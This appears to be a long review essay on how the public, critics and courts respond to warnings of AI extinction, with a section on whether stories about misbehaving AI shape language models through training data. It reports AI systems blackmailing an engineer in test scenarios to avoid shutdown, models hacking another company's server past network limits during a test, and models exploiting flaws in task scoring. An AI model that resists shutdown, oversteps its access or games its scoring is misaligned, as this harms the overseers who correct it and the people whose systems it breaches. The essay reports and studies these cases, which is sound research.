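Some critics think the danger is imaginary, whatever the speakers' motives. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers talk about its goals because this helps them predict what it will do. He thinks the people giving the warnings then treat these goals, without saying so, as real causes that can produce further goals such as self-preservation.

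A system doesn't need desires to be dangerous, though. A chess program has no wish to win, but a player who ignores what it is aiming at will soon lose a queen. Safety depends on whether a system reliably works towards some result and finds ways around obstacles.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions for the test. By Seymour's account, the models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their tasks, got around limits on their network access and hacked the server. He says that nothing went rogue, because the models did what OpenAI had instructed, and he blames OpenAI for controlling the test badly. He may well be right that OpenAI was careless, but the behavior he recounts is close to what the experts describe, a system that pursues its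 task by means its makers tried to block. The incident is not evidence that such a system would kill everyone.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) points out that predictions of AI doom follow the pattern of religious prophecies, in which a corrupt world goes through a time of trials and ends in either destruction or paradise. He mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events and concludes that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to ask for evidence. But nobody could have compiled the list if one of the predicted extinctions had happened, and a fear can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be reasonable, as fear of nuclear war is.

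Other critics reject only part of what Coxon said. In *Two dire warnings*, Gary Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but calls his account of dangerous thinking at the two companies disconcerting and "plausible". Ball objects less to the numbers than to the assumption that people who build AI know best how it will affect the world. His objection is fair because training a model doesn't teach anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction, but it applies equally to builders who say AI will be safe. Ball also calls extinction a story the industry has imposed on everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with his own examples of Bostrom and Hawking.

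People who distrust AI companies do not always dismiss warnings about AI as advertising. Villarreal (2026), a Marxist who hopes for a new phase of class struggle, has no commercial reason to promote Anthropic. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, he says that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take all the laboratories' claims at face value, but he still concludes that current methods are on track to produce artificial general intelligence "with all the associated risks".

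### Do the warnings distract from present harm?

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that AI is already doing serious damage and suggests that exaggeration can add to it. People who have heard that AI is almost superhuman are more willing to use it in war or health care before it is ready, and those who don't know the technology well are more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, a warning about superintelligence meant to make people more careful could instead make a doctor trust a chatbot too much.

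Merchant also thinks the warnings misplace the blame. People have used AI to replace workers, conduct surveillance and generate lists of people to kill, and he thinks the public should worry about these people and their companies. Marcus likewise complains that Coxon said too little about current harms.

The best reply is that the same measures can address both kinds of danger. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published, like Seymour's essay, in Jacobin, accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them will require confronting the AI industry's concentrated power. Someone who wants to make companies answer for surveillance may also want outsiders to inspect their most advanced models. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which would restrict the companies whichever danger one cares about.

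However, attention is limited, and a reporter who spends a week on extinction has a week less for chatbots that give bad medical advice. Experiments can test whether hearing about extinction makes ordinary people less worried about present harms.

### When plaintiffs quote the warnings

Some plaintiffs have treated the warnings that Jones hears as boasts more like admissions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

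The other group, chatbot subscribers, complained about the remedy. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the subscribers accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

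The subscribers are as suspicious of the companies as Seymour is, but their theory conflicts with the idea that the warnings are only a sales pitch, because it depends on the leaders having agreed to a slowdown they meant to carry out. The non-profits need a court to take the warnings seriously.

Neither suit shows that the warnings are sincere or accurate, since a plaintiff can quote an executive's words without believing them. But a chief executive who talks about extinction to impress investors may now have those words quoted in court. If that risk deters promoters more than sincere speakers, the warnings people still hear will be slightly better evidence of sincerity.

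## What do people believe after hearing a warning about AI?

On average, people who read that AI could cause a catastrophe come to see it as somewhat more capable of causing one, and they keep worrying about the harm it already does. The few experiments on such warnings show no clear boomerang effect. Polls show that most Americans are concerned about AI's threat to humanity, but they don't measure how much of that concern comes from warnings. Far fewer treat the threat as a political priority.

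### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement complained that it would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

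The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines described AI as an existential risk, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's praised its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across the three sets.

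Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The researchers adjusted the p-values for the many hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
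|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
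| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. So the headlines had a modest effect in the intended direction. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of distracting people from those harms.

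The only result that favours the critics is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it, although it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. They may not have been picturing extinction, or a ten-point scale may leave little room to rate anything above a serious harm.

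These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary readers less worried about bias or lost jobs. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they do not show whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Which messages move people?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was very strong, with answers about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not (a ratio called the Bayes factor). The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

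The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. This could be a problem for anyone who warns about AI to win support for safety testing, since fear appeals seem to work better when people believe the remedy works. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after people read the warning, so some of the change may come from the difference in questions.

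The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms, for example with the word "think". This language made little or no immediate difference to what people believed, although critics often blame it for exaggerated ideas about AI.

Hopeful messages may build more support for some AI policies than frightening ones. Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford compared emotional appeals about existential risk from AI in a study of 1,200 Americans. Frightening messages raised people's sense of the risk the most. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they convinced people that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Roniger was reluctant to make firm recommendations from one study.

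*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment about jobs, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

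The statements also brought people's opinions closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative. If motivated reasoning had dominated, each group would have resisted the message it disliked.

Some studies measure which message people prefer rather than whether it changes their minds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw the messages four at a time and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This ranking is useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message. Messages about existential risk may still persuade people, though, since some theme had to come last. Participants were also guessing what would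 move them to act, and people can be wrong about that.

The research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei left liberals fairly convinced that AI could be catastrophic, but did not convince conservatives. In August the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in. The account was much more persuasive than the warnings, and many participants were horrified.

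An actual incident may well be better evidence than a chief executive's opinion. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but apparently did not dismiss the danger.

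### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

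In the survey, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The estimated average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer moved up a full range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

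The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the argument. Of the 15 who knew a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who knew a great deal, 22% raised it and 3% lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised it, and two lowered it.

These percentages represent only nine newcomers (60%) and two experts (20%). The two experts could easily have changed their answers by chance. If the difference is real, experts may have heard little new in the talk but found some of Kestin's counterarguments convincing. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

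The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even before it began, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the talk's effect. The organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people impressed by the argument might have underestimated how much they had already known. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, who had an interest in showing that the talk worked. The survey is still a reasonable sign that interested newcomers can hear the full argument without being put off.

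### What Americans said in September 2026

Three national polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. *Politico*'s pollsters questioned 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Several news outlets rounded the total of 63% up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is an exaggeration, because many of the 63% saw only a moderate risk and the question was not about fear.

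In CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Earlier polls generally found less concern, but the questions differed too much for the results to show a trend. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a poll from late 2024, and YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes one from March 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June.

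| When | Source | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% concerned |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
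| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. People may also say a catastrophe is likely without having thought much about it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion.

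Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. Experts who warn about loss of control are therefore speaking to a public that is more worried about misuse. Someone can understand the argument about loss of control and still think terrorists or governments are more dangerous, so this result does not mean people have misunderstood the experts.

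The policies people favour also depend on the choices pollsters offer. In *Politico*'s poll, 48% favoured pausing development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% favoured continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, and 47% chose to slow down while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

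Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI can depend heavily on the alternative they are offered. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but when the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each quote the result that suits them as proof of what Americans want.

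### Did the warnings cause the concern?

Polls taken after a news event cannot show what the event caused, because they don't show what people would have said without it. Coxon's resignation came weeks after news of the Hugging Face break-in, and within days Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown. Concern was also rising beforehand, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in a June survey.

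Asking the same question before and after Coxon's posts, or comparing people who saw them with people who didn't, would run into the same problems as the studies of *The Day After*. Pollsters who were already running a survey on 8 September could get better evidence by comparing people questioned just before the posts with similar people questioned just after. This evidence would cover only the first few days.

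Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings and incidents of those six months may have had little effect on this opinion, or something else may have offset them. People may also have become more afraid for humanity without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse.

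### Are liberals and conservatives moving apart?

In the United States, concern about extinction from AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Because conservatives' concern hardly changed, this does not look like a boomerang effect among them.

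The partisan gap is smaller on other questions. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. They differed more on whether to pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. An analysis by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

Political division does not seem inevitable elsewhere either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between invented proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and this preference was the same on the left and the right.

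The partisan gap in YouGov's polls can be consistent with Battiston and colleagues' finding that statements brought opinions together, because their participants all read statements by fictional politicians. Outside an experiment, people choose their own news and hear about AI from politicians they already like or dislike. Trump, for example, has dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried, though nobody has shown that it did.

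### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

In a *Politico* poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders genuinely believe their warnings of extinction, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI seem more powerful or important. That 26% is probably the best available estimate of how common this reversed reading is. The poll doesn't show whether these respondents became keener on AI, or whether they would also dismiss a warning from someone with nothing to sell.

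Many people must believe that the leaders of AI companies mean their warnings and still not trust them, because Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders. In the spring, Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) and told them that Musk considers AI more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but most did not trust Musk to manage the risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about.

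### Concern without action

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests several psychological reasons for such gaps: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and a danger that nobody has experienced seems abstract. These are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. Fear of death also cannot be the whole explanation, because Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap when the subject was jobs. They offered participants a choice of real Change.org petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the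 sample did.

Some of those people may not have wanted to give their names to another website, or may have wanted to finish the survey. Others may have thought a signature would achieve nothing. The researchers calculate that 3% of the US population would still be 6.8 million signatures, although that assumes every American gets the same invitation.

People who don't act on warnings about extinction may still support regulating AI. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a way to shut them down in a crisis.

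## Do AI systems learn bad behaviour from stories that warn of it?

AI systems can learn bad behaviour from stories that warn of it, at least when the models are small. Researchers who trained a language model on extra text about misbehaving AI found that it misbehaved slightly more often in tests. But later training erased that effect, and text about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour by much more than the other text had increased it. Anthropic has blamed fiction for blackmail by its own models, but has not shown that fiction was the cause.

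Some founders of AI companies drew on fiction and warnings when they decided what to build. Here the machine itself is the audience.

### How predicting text could shape behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and software adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The collection includes novels, film plots, research papers on deceptive AI and arguments about extinction. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to make the model behave like a helpful assistant.

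To predict stories well, a model has to learn how characters behave. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. After training on many such plots, a model may predict that an AI facing shutdown will resist. If someone then tells the model that it is an AI about to be shut down, it may resist too. Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for cases where a model behaves worse because its training data describes AI behaving badly.

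Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which a model acted on a description in its training data. Researchers trained the model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Someone who reads a warning backwards mistakes the author's judgement, but a model can learn the behaviour a story warns against without misunderstanding the story. Pretraining rewards it for predicting the villain's next line, whether or not the author condemns the villain. A model could explain the moral of *2001* correctly and still act like HAL in a test. The closest human parallel is the American anti-drug campaign. Its evaluators suspected that teenagers had understood the advertisements but also concluded from them that drug use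 was common.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout (2025), set out the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* and called for experiments. He later told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models often misbehave in ways people had predicted online. He acknowledged that the predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for.

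### Training models on good and bad examples

The most direct test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got the ordinary text plus artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

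The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had written documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

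| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that what people write about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from warnings. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by six points on questions that resembled them and had no effect on other questions.

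The documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better than filtering. Many of them describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model, by contrast, had hardly any examples of AI facing such a choice.

These are small models answering multiple-choice questions. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may not match what the model itself would do with real tools and a long task. Training was too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

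### How much survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps it had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made the behaviour easier to train away. But bad examples added near the end of pretraining left some models worse after post-training.

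An earlier Anthropic experiment also found that later training removed most of the harm. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes how researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task, but the difference shrank sharply after any post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

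OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of the company's commercial model o4-mini. It compared three copies of the model: one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, one trained on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and one trained on neither set. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. They still ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller.

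The two copies trained on documents about AI conduct scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. On the other two, the copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document. On tests that required the model to carry out tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make AI misconduct more salient to a model. If so, warnings could help, but the company did not test this explanation, and 340 million tokens may have been too few to have a lasting effect.

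Two newer studies reached different conclusions about how durable such training is. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour the lowest price over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

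If a few examples of behaviour can so easily override what a model learns from descriptions, stories about AI, whether evil or good, may have little effect after post-training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found deeper effects from starting earlier. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents used to train a model with 3 billion parameters. The model chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. It may therefore matter more for commercial models, but both models are tiny by comparison.

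### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. A year later the company wrote on X that it thought the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports. Ars Technica ran the story under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

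In the company's research post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test had the model act on its own with software tools. They think the model, in this unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction.

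Some of their evidence fits this explanation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if safety training had attached good conduct to the character called Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories were related to blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through further training with rewards.

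But we can't tell what caused a problem just from the fact that a remedy works. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without the science fiction to see whether it stopped blackmailing people. In an example they publish, the model reasons that being decommissioned would stop it from pursuing the goal in its instructions, so it should use what it knows about the engineer's affair. A capable system could plausibly reach that conclusion without copying any story, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

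The evidence is better for a narrower case. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that an early version sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research. According to a passage from its safety report quoted in a comment on TurnTrout's post, the model mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from those experiments. This shows that published text about a misbehaving AI can affect a commercial model. However, the text was a set of test transcripts about Claude itself, which is very different from a Hollywood film. Anthropic took further measures to remove the behaviour.

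Beginning with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed its training to include documents about the constitution, stories about well-behaved AIs and more varied safety exercises, some of which include software tools. It also trains models on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In experiments, training on only 3 million tokens of this advice almost eliminated misconduct in a set of tests that included blackmail. Opus 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in the company's tests, but because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the stories contributed.

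### Should writers hold back?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, agreed with Turner's argument but feared that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI, so he asked for a disclaimer. Turner at first replied that whether people should have produced such text was an empirical question, since public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it. He then added a disclaimer to his post, under the heading "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He did not want pessimists to stop sharing their views, and doubted that their silence would make a difference among trillions of tokens.

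Some arithmetic supports him. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples to raise the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points on closely related questions, in a model trained on far less text than commercial ones. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take more than 40,000 novels. A famous story also generates reviews, summaries and imitations, which increase its share of the training data, but one more essay about extinction will hardly change that data.

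AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, makes the same argument and adds that post-training shapes a model's values more than text from the web does. The group publishes warnings and so has an interest in this conclusion, though later experiments mostly support its claim about post-training. The group makes an exception for text about a specific named model, which may have more influence because a later model could identify with it. The Claude 4 episode fits this exception. Researchers who publish transcripts of misconduct therefore have more reason to be careful than novelists do.

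Martin Randall, a commenter on Turner's post, argued that withholding warnings makes sense only under odd conditions. If ordinary human text cannot make a model dangerous, warnings do no harm in this way. If it can, developers need to know, so somebody has to write about the danger. Silence would be best only if everything people write were safe except the warnings, and it is too late for silence because warnings such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist.

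Suppressing warnings would do much more than remove a few gloomy stories. It would stop legislators from debating the dangers and researchers from checking one another's tests for blackmail or deception. Another commenter suggested a milder option for worried website owners, which is to ask AI companies' software not to collect their pages. People could still read the pages, though some companies may not comply.

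### Should developers filter the data?

Developers can remove text about dangerous AI, label it as bad, or add better examples. Removal is crude, since the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data. Adding good examples without filtering worked far better than filtering alone, and about as well as doing both. However, the models trained with added examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

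A model that knows nothing about misconduct may also be less useful, since it needs to understand how AI systems go wrong to help with safety research. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the harmful documents and adding comments to them. Others want better stories. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) discusses how to improve what models read, and Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for AI fiction.

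The case for filtering is stronger for practical security details. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that a model that has never read about the measures meant to contain it would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Developers can leave these details out of the training data without taking them off the web.

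## How can a cautionary story stop its audience siding with the wrong character?

A writer can probably reduce the risk of viewers siding with the wrong character by making the story's judgement clear, giving them a better character to like, and testing the story on its intended audience. Health dramas made in roughly this way have changed behaviour in field trials. But those trials tested whole serials, so they give little evidence about which feature caused the change. In an experiment that varied the main character's attitude, prejudiced viewers liked a character who expressed no opinion more than one who changed his or her mind.

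### The advice of 1946

Patricia Kendall and Katherine Wolf found that many men took the Mr Biggott cartoons for racist propaganda, and they advised the American Jewish Committee on how to fix them. According to Giner-Monfort, they wanted Mr Biggott to be an unmistakable stereotype and the satire to be easy to recognise. They suggested adding a third figure to show the tolerant behaviour the cartoons were meant to encourage. They also recommended a longer form, because a single image left too much room for misunderstanding. The Bureau's next studies for the committee used comics that told a story over several panels.

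The committee's own staff had instead advised on who should see the cartoons. One cartoon showed Mr Biggott arguing with a Protestant chaplain over whether Jesus was Jewish. The staff recommended it for Protestant churches but not for working-class readers, many of whom were Catholic and might be surprised to see anyone argue with a clergyman.

Kendall and Wolf based their remedies on interviews about cartoons that had failed. Such interviews are a sensible source of ideas, but they do not show that the ideas work. *All in the Family* later followed most of their advice. It ran for years, made Archie Bunker a recognisable type, and had his son-in-law Mike argue with him. Most viewers thought Mike made more sense, but the more prejudiced viewers were still more likely than the rest to admire Archie. Adding a character who argues with the bigot may not help much if the bigot is more fun to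 watch.

### Sabido's method

Entertainment-education is drama made to change a specified belief or behaviour, then tested to see whether it does. Its best-known method comes from Miguel Sabido, a theatre director who became a producer at the Mexican television network Televisa. He had noticed the effects of *Simplemente María*, a Peruvian soap opera from 1969 about a maid who learns to read and prospers with her sewing machine. Housewives across Latin America reported that their maids were asking for evenings off to take literacy classes. The Singer company's sales rose sharply, and it gave the leading actress a small gold sewing machine.

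Sabido set out to produce such effects on purpose. In Sabido's own account, he planned each project in three columns, with a testable hypothesis in the first, the production techniques meant to bring about the effect in the second, and the evaluation in the third. His serials use three kinds of character:

- Positive role models behave as the makers hope viewers will.
- Negative role models do what the serial is meant to discourage.
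- Transitional characters start out undecided or on the wrong side and change during the story.

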